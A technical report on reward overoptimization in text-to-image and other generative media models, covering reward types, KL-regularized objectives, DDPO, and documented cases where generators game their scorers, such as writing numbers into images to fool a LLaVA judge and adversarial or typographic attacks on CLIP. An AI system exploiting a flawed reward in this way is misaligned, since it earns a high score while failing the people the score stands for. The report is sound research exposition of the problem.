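# Reward overoptimization in text-to-image diffusion and other generative media models

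## How media generators are trained against a reward

Reward overoptimization is a training failure in which an automatic score of a model's outputs keeps rising while the outputs get worse. In generative media models, which produce images, video, speech and music, the usual signs are harsh color, distorted detail and outputs that all resemble one another. Developers first train a neural network to imitate a very large collection of existing material. The failure arises later, when they adjust the network so that its outputs score higher on a reward, a number that another program computes for each output as a stand-in for what people want.

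Researchers borrowed this later stage from language models, and it has spread quickly. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes image generators as having entered an era of post-training by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on one family of methods. Most of the evidence concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture.

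### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the developer takes a picture x₀, blends it with random static ε, and has the network estimate the static from the blend. The blend at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure static) as t rises. The training loss is the squared difference between the true static and the estimate. The network also receives the picture's caption, so its estimates come to depend on the words.

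To generate an image, a procedure called the sampler starts from pure static, uses the trained network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats, often about 50 times. Each round is called a denoising step. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most popular samplers draw the result of each step from a bell curve centered on a value the network computes. The probability of each step is therefore easy to calculate, although the probability of the finished image is not.

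Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in a current commercial-grade generator. The blend of image x₀ and noise ε is now a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with velocity ε − x₀. The network learns to predict that velocity from xₜ, t and the prompt. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0. Its path generally bends, because the network can only predict an average over all the image-and-noise pairs whose lines pass through a given point. The procedure is deterministic, so the same noise and prompt give the same image. Reinforcement learning needs variation to learn from, so the methods for flow models have to put randomness back in.

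Both kinds of model usually work on latents instead of pixels. A separate network, the encoder, compresses each training picture into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent. All the noising and denoising happens on latents, which takes much less computation, and a decoder turns the final latent into a picture. A reward model normally needs the decoded picture, so any method that backpropagates from the reward to the generator must also backpropagate through the decoder.

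Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them:

guided estimate = w · (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) · (estimate without prompt)

A weight of w = 1 gives the ordinary estimate. At w = 5, which Black and colleagues used, the sampler takes five times the first estimate and subtracts four times the second, which exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) found that users of its image-generation website usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3, even though high guidance makes a set of images less like real ones on the standard statistical measure. So a loss of realism does not by itself prove overoptimization.

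Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so a layer's output becomes Wx + BAx. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 4, LoRA trains 8,000 parameters instead of a million.

### The kinds of reward

CLIP similarity is the simplest reward that takes account of the prompt. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that map pictures and captions into the same vector space. The cosine of the angle between a picture's vector and a prompt's vector measures how well the picture matches the prompt. This score is a poor predictor of which images people prefer. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used it to predict which of two images people had chosen, and it was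 right 65.1 percent of the time on the paper's own test set and 57.1 percent on another, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

An aesthetic predictor estimates how beautiful people would find an image, without using the prompt. The standard one comes from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a linear model, or a single weighted sum, on top of CLIP's image vector. It was trained on ratings of 176,000 synthetic images, on a scale from 1 to 10, along with ratings of 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs. More complex networks had slightly lower error, but LAION chose the linear model because its rankings looked best to the team. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1, the open model in most early experiments, trained it on images with a predicted score of 5 or more, so researchers later fine-tuned the model against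 a predictor that had helped select its training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an audit of the predictor, reports that filtering with it disproportionately keeps images whose captions mention women and removes those whose captions mention men.

Preference models learn from choices between two images made from the same prompt. Nearly all rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability:

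P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If one image scores a point higher than another, the model gives it a 73 percent chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Because only differences between scores matter, the score has no natural zero and no ceiling at which an image counts as good enough. The early preference models start from CLIP or from BLIP, a similar image-and-text network. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. PickScore, the Pick-a-Pic model, was trained on the choices of people generating pictures for themselves.

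| Preference model | Comparisons | Starting network | Accuracy on its own test set | A person's accuracy on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 | BLIP | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | 583,747 | CLIP | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | CLIP | 83.3% | 78.1% |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the test sets differ in difficulty. The LAION predictor did no better than chance on the Pick-a-Pic test but reached 76.8 percent on the HPSv2 test, ahead of ImageReward. The HPSv2 test mixes real photographs with outputs from nine generators of very unequal quality, so general polish presumably decides many of the pairs. The last column shows how much people disagree. A preference model learns only an average taste, which is why it can beat an individual.

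The datasets and networks have grown since. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected 1.17 million comparisons and replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a network that takes in pictures and text and produces text. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained their reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare the outputs of different models.

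Object detectors supply a narrower reward. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used OWL-ViT, a detector that takes a text query such as "strawberry" and returns boxes around the matching objects, each with a confidence score. They added strawberries to bowls of fruit by rewarding high scores, and removed the people from a market scene by penalizing high scores. Other rewards of this type count objects or use text recognition to check spelling in the picture. These rewards are hard to dispute on what they check, but they don't measure how the rest of the picture looks.

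Vision-language judges are the most flexible kind of reward. Black and colleagues had the model LLaVA describe each image and used the description's similarity in meaning to the prompt as the reward. In the Qwen work, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned separate judges for fidelity to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits, each grading images from 1 to 5. The reward is the average of the five grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so it can fall between whole numbers. Ban and colleagues had a language model turn 10,000 prompts into checklists with a total of 182,000 yes-or-no questions. The reward was the fraction of a prompt's questions that the judge answered with yes.

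### Ways of raising the score

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the generator; the user draws n images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reward-weighted training repeats the denoising training on the model's own images, with more weight on those that scored well. Policy-gradient fine-tuning makes the denoising steps behind high-scoring images more probable and needs only the value of the reward (the section on aesthetic scores gives the derivation). Reward backpropagation computes how changes to each pixel would affect the reward, then passes this gradient back through the sampler to update the generator's weights. Preference-pair training, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known form, needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred image in a pair relative to the rejected one, measured against the generator as it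 was before this training (the reference model).

These methods differ in how far their outputs can depart from what the original model usually produces. Selection works only if the model already produces high-reward images often enough, as Ma and colleagues note in their survey, and reward-weighted training has difficulty reaching outputs unlike those it started with. Reinforcement learning can find images that the reference model almost never made, which makes it attractive but also risky, because nobody has checked whether the reward is accurate on such images.

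### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the automatic score that training raises. The gold reward is the true objective, or the best available stand-in for it, such as fresh human ratings. Both can rise together for a while, and during that time the fine-tuning is working. Overoptimization, which many authors call reward hacking, is training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls.

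More preference data have not eliminated reward overoptimization. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent open model, against only their own preference model, the score kept rising while actual quality soon leveled off and then declined. The same happened with PickScore, which was trained on roughly a tenth as much data.

### The regularized objective

The common safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Write p for the distribution of images that the fine-tuned model produces for a prompt, p_ref for that of the reference model, and r for the proxy reward. Training then maximizes

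E_p[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p / p_ref) over images from the fine-tuned model. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Multiply p_ref by exp(r/β) for every image, and let Z be the total, so that q = p_ref · exp(r/β) / Z is again a distribution. Substituting q into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

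β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q)

The first part does not depend on p. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals q. The best distribution is therefore q itself:

p ∝ p_ref · exp(r/β)

If one image scores d points higher than another, its frequency relative to the other increases by a factor of exp(d/β). Black and colleagues use the same exponential weights in their reward-weighted baseline, but their β is the inverse of this one.

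An invented example shows the formula's effect when the proxy reward is wrong for a rare kind of image. Suppose a generator makes three kinds of image. Natural images make up 70% of its output and have a reward of 5 on both the proxy and gold scales. Stylized images make up 29%, with a proxy reward of 6 and a gold reward of 6.5. Oversaturated images make up the remaining 1%, with a proxy reward of 7.5 but a gold reward of 2, the score people would give them.

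At β = 1, after dividing out the common factor exp(5), the three weights are 0.70, 0.29 × e ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × exp(2.5) ≈ 0.12. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.61, gives the new shares. The other columns follow the same way.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of natural images | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| Share of stylized images | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
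| Share of oversaturated images | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Mean proxy reward | 5.32 | 5.68 | 6.35 | 7.39 |
| Mean gold reward | 5.41 | 5.51 | 4.71 | 2.31 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 4.10 |

At β = 1, stylized images have gained the most and people would be slightly happier on average, but the gold score has already passed its peak of about 5.53, near β = 1.3. By β = 0.77 the whole gain is gone. At β = 0.25 the factor for oversaturated images relative to natural ones is exp(10), about 22,000, so they make up nearly all of the output. The proxy score rises smoothly throughout, so the fall in the gold score can't be detected from it.

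An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. On pairs of reference-model images that differ in kind, the proxy gives the higher score to the image with the higher gold reward 95 percent of the time. That is better than any preference model in the earlier table, because almost every such pair contains one natural image and one stylized image. On pairs from the model at β = 0.25, the same proxy's accuracy is below 1 percent.

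Best-of-n selection has the same problem without any training. With 64 draws, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one image is oversaturated. The proxy selects an oversaturated image whenever one is present, which lowers mean gold to 4.37. In training with no KL term (β = 0), the optimum consists only of oversaturated images, with a mean proxy of 7.5 and a mean gold of 2. Real training runs stop after a limited number of updates, usually well short of any such optimum, so both run length and β limit how far the model moves toward it.

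## How images fool rewards for matching the prompt

Problems with prompt-matching scores appeared in 2021, before researchers began fine-tuning diffusion models against rewards. OpenAI released CLIP that January, and people soon used it to make pictures by adjusting an arbitrary starting image until CLIP's score for a chosen caption was high. Only the image changed while the networks' weights stayed fixed, but fine-tuning later faced the same optimization problem.

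### CLIP similarity as a target

If f(x) is CLIP's vector for an image x and g(c) is its vector for a caption c, the cosine score is

s(x, c) = f(x) · g(c) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(c)‖)

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, according to *CLIPAG* (2023). Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs. The score is therefore informative about images like those in the data, but training barely constrains it for images that nobody would photograph, draw or post online.

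One popular method of the time, described in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022), paired CLIP with VQGAN, a network that decodes a grid of numbers into a picture. The program computed CLIP's cosine similarity between the picture and the prompt, followed its gradient back through CLIP and the decoder, and adjusted the grid to raise it. Using a decoder was partly a precaution, since *CLIPDraw*, which describes a related tool that adjusts the curves of a drawing, had warned that optimized images often stop looking natural or fool the scorer. According to *CLIPAG*, such projects avoided adjusting pixels directly for this reason.

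An image's CLIP score for a prompt can rise even when the image still doesn't match the prompt. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, an image generator covering 1,000 kinds of object. They started from an input that produced a dog and optimized it to raise the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture was still a dog, with slightly different colors. BigSleep, an existing program, produced no clearly recognizable animal for "blue dog" and blended the fire and the animal unnaturally for "flaming dog". Plain optimization of BigGAN's input gave even worse pictures.

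A dog can score well as a cat because many tiny changes add up. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on an ordinary image with a standard attack that moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the score. To a first approximation the score rises by

ε · Σᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ|

CLIP's usual input, 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect on the score. The attacked image looked almost identical to the original and scored much higher. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) reports that, after changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, CLIP scored pure noise and otherwise unedited photographs above the outputs of Imagic, a leading image editor, on how well they matched the requested edit. Even without an attack, the standard CLIP score favored versions of an image with a moderate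 amount of noise mixed in.

Random crops were the usual remedy. The VQGAN-CLIP program made many altered copies of the current picture by cropping, flipping, tilting and recoloring it and adding noise, then averaged the CLIP loss over all of them. The stated reason was stability: the gradient from a single image is erratic, while most of what a picture shows survives these alterations. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of average against adversarial images:

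s_avg(x, c) = E[s(x′, c)]

where x′ is a randomly altered copy of x. A perturbation that depends on an exact arrangement of pixels tends to stop working once the picture shifts or changes color. To fool the average, it must fool CLIP on most of the copies at once. A real cat still looks like a cat in nearly all of them.

Raising the averaged score quickly turned the dog into a white cat. The plain score rose about as much as it had in the failed run, where raising the plain score had not raised the average in the same way. This suggests a simple way to check any high CLIP score, which is to alter the image slightly and see whether the score stays high.

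Averaging over altered views of an image reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that optimizing over 32 such views produced interpretable images even with ordinary CLIP. Those images still had considerably more fine-grained noise than images produced with CLIP models trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

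In diffusion models, CLIP guidance shifts each denoising step along the gradient of the CLIP score. Most of these steps involve noisy, half-finished images, which ordinary CLIP was not trained on, so the gradients can be inaccurate. OpenAI therefore trained versions of CLIP on noised images for its GLIDE model (*GLIDE*, 2021). The image encoder received the noisy image xₜ and the step number t, and the training objective stayed the same. Training on noise presumably also makes the faintest perturbations less useful for fooling CLIP, because the noise masks them.

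Even so, classifier-free guidance often gave more realistic pictures than guidance from the noise-trained CLIP. It also won in human evaluations, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field. One likely advantage is that classifier-free guidance has no separate scorer to fool, since it only compares two estimates from the generator.

### Words in the picture

CLIP can also respond to a written word as it does to the thing the word names, a weakness that is plain to anyone who looks at the image. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found many units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to a subject in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to the color yellow and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

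CLIP probably learned to read because captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, so reading helps match the two. As a result, a written word can move an image's vector in a similar direction to a picture of the thing it names. The two effects add almost linearly, so enough writing can outweigh the object shown.

A typographic attack exploits CLIP's response to text within an image. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a list of candidate labels and picks the closest. When the word "iPod" was written eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and "meerkat" 0.2 percent. CLIP also labeled a poodle a piggy bank when dollar signs were drawn over it, because one unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Handwriting works too, and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* notes that the attack requires only pen and paper.

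Users soon found that CLIP is less likely to mislabel an object with a word written on it if one of the candidate labels mentions the writing. This remedy usually isn't available for a reward, which compares the image with a single text, the user's prompt. A generator could therefore earn some of the reward for depicting an object by writing the object's name in the image.

### Fine-tuning against CLIP and a classifier

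In two short experiments in 2023, Clark and colleagues found the same problems when fine-tuning with DRaFT, their reward backpropagation method. One experiment used plain CLIP similarity as the reward and "a raccoon washing dishes" as the prompt. The CLIP score improved, but after many steps the pictures got worse. The evidence is a training curve and some sample images, which show the pattern but don't measure how much quality the model lost.

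Rewards built on CLIP can still improve prompt-matching. Clark and colleagues also trained a model using a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. The trained model depicted the raccoon prompt correctly almost every time, while the original did so less than half the time. Unlike plain CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on human choices between pictures, and people tend to reject badly degraded ones.

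The other experiment deliberately rewarded a wrong answer. The prompt named a bear, a dog or a mouse, but the reward was log P(cat | image), the logarithm of the probability that the image showed a cat according to ResNet-50, a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The fine-tuned generator mostly kept the shape of the animal in the prompt and gave it cat-like textures instead of drawing a whole cat, presumably because this was a smaller departure from its usual output. Clark and colleagues attribute the result to a known bias of such classifiers, which rely heavily on surface texture. An optimizer with access to the gradient can therefore exaggerate a real, visible feature that the scorer weighs too heavily, and doesn't always produce invisible noise.

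### The counting experiment

A vision-language judge looks like a safer reward because it can put what is in the image into words. Black and colleagues tested this in 2023 with their LLaVA reward. They asked LLaVA "what is happening in this image?" and scored its answer against the prompt with BERTScore, which gives every word a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The version they used, called recall, takes each word of the prompt, finds the most similar word in the description and averages the results:

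R = (1/|c|) · Σ_w max_v cos(w, v)

Here w runs over the |c| words of the prompt and v over the words of the description. The score is high when the description covers everything in the prompt, and extra words in the description do not directly lower it.

The failure occurred on prompts of the form "n animals", where the generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, learned to write something like the requested number into the picture. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

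This result probably began with a few of the many samples for such a prompt containing lettering, which is common in web images. If LLaVA interprets the lettering as "six turtles" and includes that in its description, the description covers the prompt and gets a high BERTScore, however many animals the image shows. Policy-gradient fine-tuning then makes every denoising step that produced the sample more probable, including the steps that formed the letters. Rough lettering may well have been easier for an early diffusion model to learn than drawing exactly six turtles.

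The typographic attacks arose even though training used only the judge's reward values and not its gradients, so restricting a training method to reward values does not prevent them. The weakness probably came from the CLIP encoder through which LLaVA, the judge, receives images. Goh and colleagues had found the same weakness in this kind of network two years earlier.

Black and colleagues present the case as an example and do not report how often the generator wrote numbers or how often it drew the right count. The example still shows clearly how the proxy reward can diverge from the gold reward, since anyone can count the turtles.

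### The drift toward cartoons

The paper's main prompt-matching runs also produced a less obvious change, though they otherwise succeeded. Each prompt paired one of 45 common animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the images followed the prompts much more closely, even for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never depicted correctly. Since the model had no correct images of these prompts to reinforce, it could improve on them only through what it learned from the others.

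At the same time, nearly all the images became more like cartoons or artworks, although the reward did not measure style. Black and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The original training data may show animals doing human activities mostly in illustrations, so following the prompt leads to a cartoon. Or LLaVA may recognize simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily, which would earn them higher rewards.

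They did not test either hypothesis, but a test is easy to devise. If the training data are responsible, the drift should appear with any competent judge and should weaken for activities that people usually photograph. If LLaVA is responsible, the style should change when another model replaces it. The cause matters in deciding whether this counts as overoptimization. A cartoon dolphin on a bicycle matches the prompt, but a user who wanted a photograph has lost realism, which the reward did not measure.

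### Detectors and text recognition

Object detectors seem to solve the turtle problem. A detector draws a box around each turtle and a program counts the boxes, so lettering above the animals earns no reward. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that developers now also use as a reward, applies this method to prompts that specify objects, numbers, colors and positions. A detector locates the objects, and fixed rules compare the boxes with the prompt. To check color, GenEval uses CLIP to classify the area inside the box. Other rewards use Grounding DINO, which, like OWL-ViT, accepts free-form phrases.

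These checks discard any box whose confidence falls below a threshold, so in principle a picture with six clear turtles and two blurred ones can pass as a picture of six. Scores without an upper limit have a different problem, because they can keep rising as more objects are added. The strawberry experiment by Clark and colleagues rewarded the summed confidence of all detections, and the bowls contained more and more strawberries as training continued.

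Text recognition, or OCR, checks the spelling of words in the picture. A common form of the reward is

r = max(0, 1 − d/n)

where n is the length of the requested text and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one text into the other. By this measure "sixx ttutttas" is five edits away from the 11 characters of "six turtles", so it would earn about 0.55. The formula ignores the typeface, the object that carries the words and everything else in the scene. Large, plain, high-contrast letters are the safest way to a full score, whether or not they suit the picture.

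Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *DenseGRPO* what happens to the qualities that such rewards leave out. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on text recognition in separate runs, using a form of group-relative reinforcement learning that estimates how much each denoising step contributes to the reward. They then measured quality on DrawBench, a separate set of general prompts, using, among other measures, DeQA, a model that predicts how people would rate an image's technical quality.

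| Measure | Original model | Trained on GenEval | Trained on text recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.97 | – |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | – | 0.95 |
| DeQA quality | 4.07 | 3.83 | 4.02 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.39 | 5.33 | 5.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.28 | 22.44 |

The model trained on GenEval became much better at the task and somewhat worse at making clean pictures. Deng and colleagues also show examples in which object counts improve while image quality declines, and they observe a similar problem with rendered text. Unlike the generator in the LLaVA case, which collected the reward without doing the task, this one mostly did the task. The rise in ImageReward fits this reading, since ImageReward measures both prompt matching and appearance.

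The damage in these runs is small, and all the measures are automatic. Training on text recognition reduced quality less than training on GenEval, but that run was also a third as long, at 1,500 updates against 4,500. The standard method, Flow-GRPO, reached 0.95 on GenEval with a DeQA score of 4.01. DenseGRPO scored only 0.02 higher on GenEval but lost about four times as much DeQA, although the two methods differ in more than how far they pushed the GenEval score. Deng and colleagues suspect that their more precise reward signal makes the generator more likely to overfit the reward model. They suggest using a larger reward model but do not test this.

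### Judges that answer questions

Question-answering rewards cover more of the prompt than a detector can, including actions, moods and relationships for which no detector exists. VQAScore, introduced in 2024, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. But a single probability doesn't show which details the answer depended on, so an image missing one object from a long prompt could still score high.

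Separate questions help with this. Ban and colleagues, for example, turned prompts into checklists that give each requirement its own yes-or-no answer. Checklists also make it easier to see what the reward doesn't check. If no question covers fingers, a hand with six fingers doesn't lower the score.

*RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of a question-answering reward to steer each image during sampling, without changing the generator's weights. The system forms a question and its correct answer from the prompt. The reward rises with the probability that a fixed language model assigns to each word of that answer, and falls when a wrong word is nearly as probable. Five other rewards apply at the same time, including image-text similarity, a preference model and a check on individual objects.

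Adding the question-answering reward to the other five improved image editing, raising the score for how well the whole picture matched the instruction from 26.5 to 29.8. On a separate test of complicated prompts, the full system raised the score of Qwen-Image, a recent open generator, from 0.61 to 0.78. These gains are large, but the tests resemble the rewards. The editing benchmark uses CLIP similarity to measure the match, and the other benchmark uses a question-answering model to grade colors, shapes and textures. Some of the improvement could therefore come from images that suit this kind of scorer, so human ratings would be more convincing.

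In addition to the judge, Susladkar and colleagues used a term that pulls each edited image back toward the original, because strong guidance could otherwise distort the layout or lead to reward hacking. When they removed this term but kept all six rewards, a standard measure of fidelity to the source image fell from 32.1 to 30.0 decibels, and one example showed a bar stool with warped geometry.

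Defenses against particular tricks have also improved. *Dyslexify* describes a way to switch off the components of CLIP that recognize text in images, without retraining. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percent on a set of photographs with misleading words added, and fell by less than 1 percent on the ordinary version. This has a drawback for a reward, because a scorer that can't recognize text can't check whether a shop sign has the right name on it. The test is also weak evidence of how the method would hold up under optimization, because the misleading words are fixed in advance, while a generator in training keeps producing new images until some score well.

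This evidence suggests that a stronger reward model closes particular loopholes but leaves others that optimization can exploit. Counting is the clearest example. When the reward used LLaVA's descriptions, the generator could raise its score by writing the number in the image. When the reward used a detector, lettering no longer helped and the counts improved, but image quality, which the detector does not measure, declined. That is still progress, since a picture with the right number of slightly degraded turtles is more useful than one with the wrong number and a misspelled label. This report later covers larger reward models and models that compare images in pairs.

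None of these experiments shows whether the best current judges would still accept a written number in place of the objects. A newer judge may be better at telling a label from the thing it names, but newer generators are also much better at writing. Where Stable Diffusion v1.4 wrote "sixx ttutttas", a model with 95 percent text accuracy could write "six turtles" correctly, perhaps on a wooden sign that looks as if it belongs in the scene.

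## Aesthetic scores as a target for reinforcement learning

Unlike prompt-matching rewards, the LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt, so a fine picture of a teapot gets the same score whether the user asked for a teapot or a wolf. It became a standard test of reward fine-tuning in 2023, and some of its failures follow from its simple formula.

### A linear score

The predictor takes CLIP's vector z for an image, rescaled to length 1, and computes

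s = w · z + b

where the vector w and the number b come from training on human ratings. The direction w is the same for every image, so turning z toward w raises the score whatever the picture shows. Among vectors of length 1, exactly one has the highest score, the one that points along w. Perfect optimization would therefore give every picture the same CLIP vector, for every prompt. Perhaps no picture can reach that point, but the reward always favors moving closer.

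Black and colleagues note that the predictor was trained on 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, and that artwork makes up most of the top-rated examples. But Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, found that about 60 percent of all the training images were photographs from an online contest. Each photograph had about 210 votes, while a generated image had 1.2 on average, so a typical generated image was rated by one person. Only 294 AI enthusiasts rated the generated images, and the 50 most active supplied 87 percent of the ratings.

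Only some kinds of artwork score well, also. When Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works of mostly modern art, the median score was 5.97 for cityscapes and 4.94 for abstract paintings. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Averaging the votes may have contributed to these differences, because contest voters had disagreed most about unconventional photographs, and a picture that half the voters love and half dislike gets the same average as one that everybody finds mediocre.

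The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on Baidu's image generator, reports a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the LAION predictor's scores and the developers' reference ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The predictor scored anime and casual snapshots too high. Biases about people are harder to establish. Filtering favors images whose captions mention women, but those images may also differ in lighting or framing, so this finding doesn't show that the women themselves raise the score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) makes this objection to earlier audits in general.

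High aesthetic scores are rare among ordinary pictures. LAION scored 2.37 billion web images with English captions, and by Schuhmann's figures about 625,000, or one in 3,800, reached 6.5. Fine-tuning can push a generator's average score past that level, where there are few ordinary pictures to check the score against.

### How DDPO works

Black and colleagues introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO, in May 2023. It treats image generation as a series of decisions. The state before each decision is the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy image xₜ. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is r(x₀, c), the score of the finished image. Training maximizes the average score, J(θ) = E[r(x₀, c)], where θ stands for the network's weights.

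Each action is a draw from a bell curve with a mean μ_θ that the network computes and a width σₜ that the sampler fixes in advance. Its log-probability is

log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

The finished image has no such formula, because countless paths of noisy images could lead to it. The log-probability of a single path, however, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, plus a term for the starting noise that does not depend on θ.

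The rest of the derivation uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Applied to the probability of a path, it gives

∇J = ∫ r · ∇p_θ(path) = ∫ r · p_θ(path) · ∇log p_θ(path) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

This is the score-function gradient, also called the policy gradient. The last expression is an average over sampled paths, so the developer can estimate it by generating images and scoring them. The reward's gradient doesn't appear, so the reward can be a file size or the output of a neural network. An update moves each mean μ_θ toward the xₜ₋₁ that the sampler drew, by an amount that depends on the final score, so random deviations that preceded a high score become more likely.

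Aesthetic scores are nearly all positive, so raw scores would reinforce almost every path. DDPO subtracts the average score for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage A, is positive for images that score above average for their prompt. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log p averages to zero, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. Every step in a path gets the same advantage, including steps that had no effect on the score.

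Generating images is slow, so DDPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the batch comes from an outdated version of the model. An importance weight corrects for this:

ρₜ = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

Strictly, the correction should use the ratio for the whole path. But a product of 50 ratios is unstable: if each were 1.1, the product would be about 117. DDPO uses each step's own ratio, an approximation that holds only while the two versions are close. To keep them close, it borrows clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximizes

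min(ρₜ · A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip() limits the ratio to the stated range. For a good image, the incentive disappears once the step is 1 + ε times as probable as before. For a bad image, it disappears at 1 − ε.

Clipping does little to prevent overoptimization because it limits only how much the model changes within one batch. The next batch starts from the updated model, so small changes add up across batches. Plain DDPO also has no KL penalty, which corresponds to β = 0 in the regularized objective.

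### Drawings and noise

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with an aesthetic reward, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. During training, its images changed from photographs to drawings. For the prompt "wolf", the mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 images had been scored. The improvement also carried over to other animals and to inanimate objects, according to The Decoder's *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data*.

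A user who types "wolf" hasn't ruled out a drawing, so the new style alone doesn't prove that the gold reward fell. The shift to drawings is still odd, because Taylor and colleagues scored 60,889 images from the Metropolitan Museum's drawings and prints department and only 13 reached 6.5.

Part of the explanation may be a bug that Clark and colleagues report in the original implementation of the aesthetic reward. Black's team gave them corrected results, with a score of 7.4 after 50,000 queries. That score covers all 45 animals and a longer run, so it isn't a corrected version of the "wolf" result. Clark and colleagues also searched for prompts that score well without any fine-tuning. Their best prompt described a stunning oil painting in cinematic, golden-hour light, which is much closer to the kind of art that scored well in the audit.

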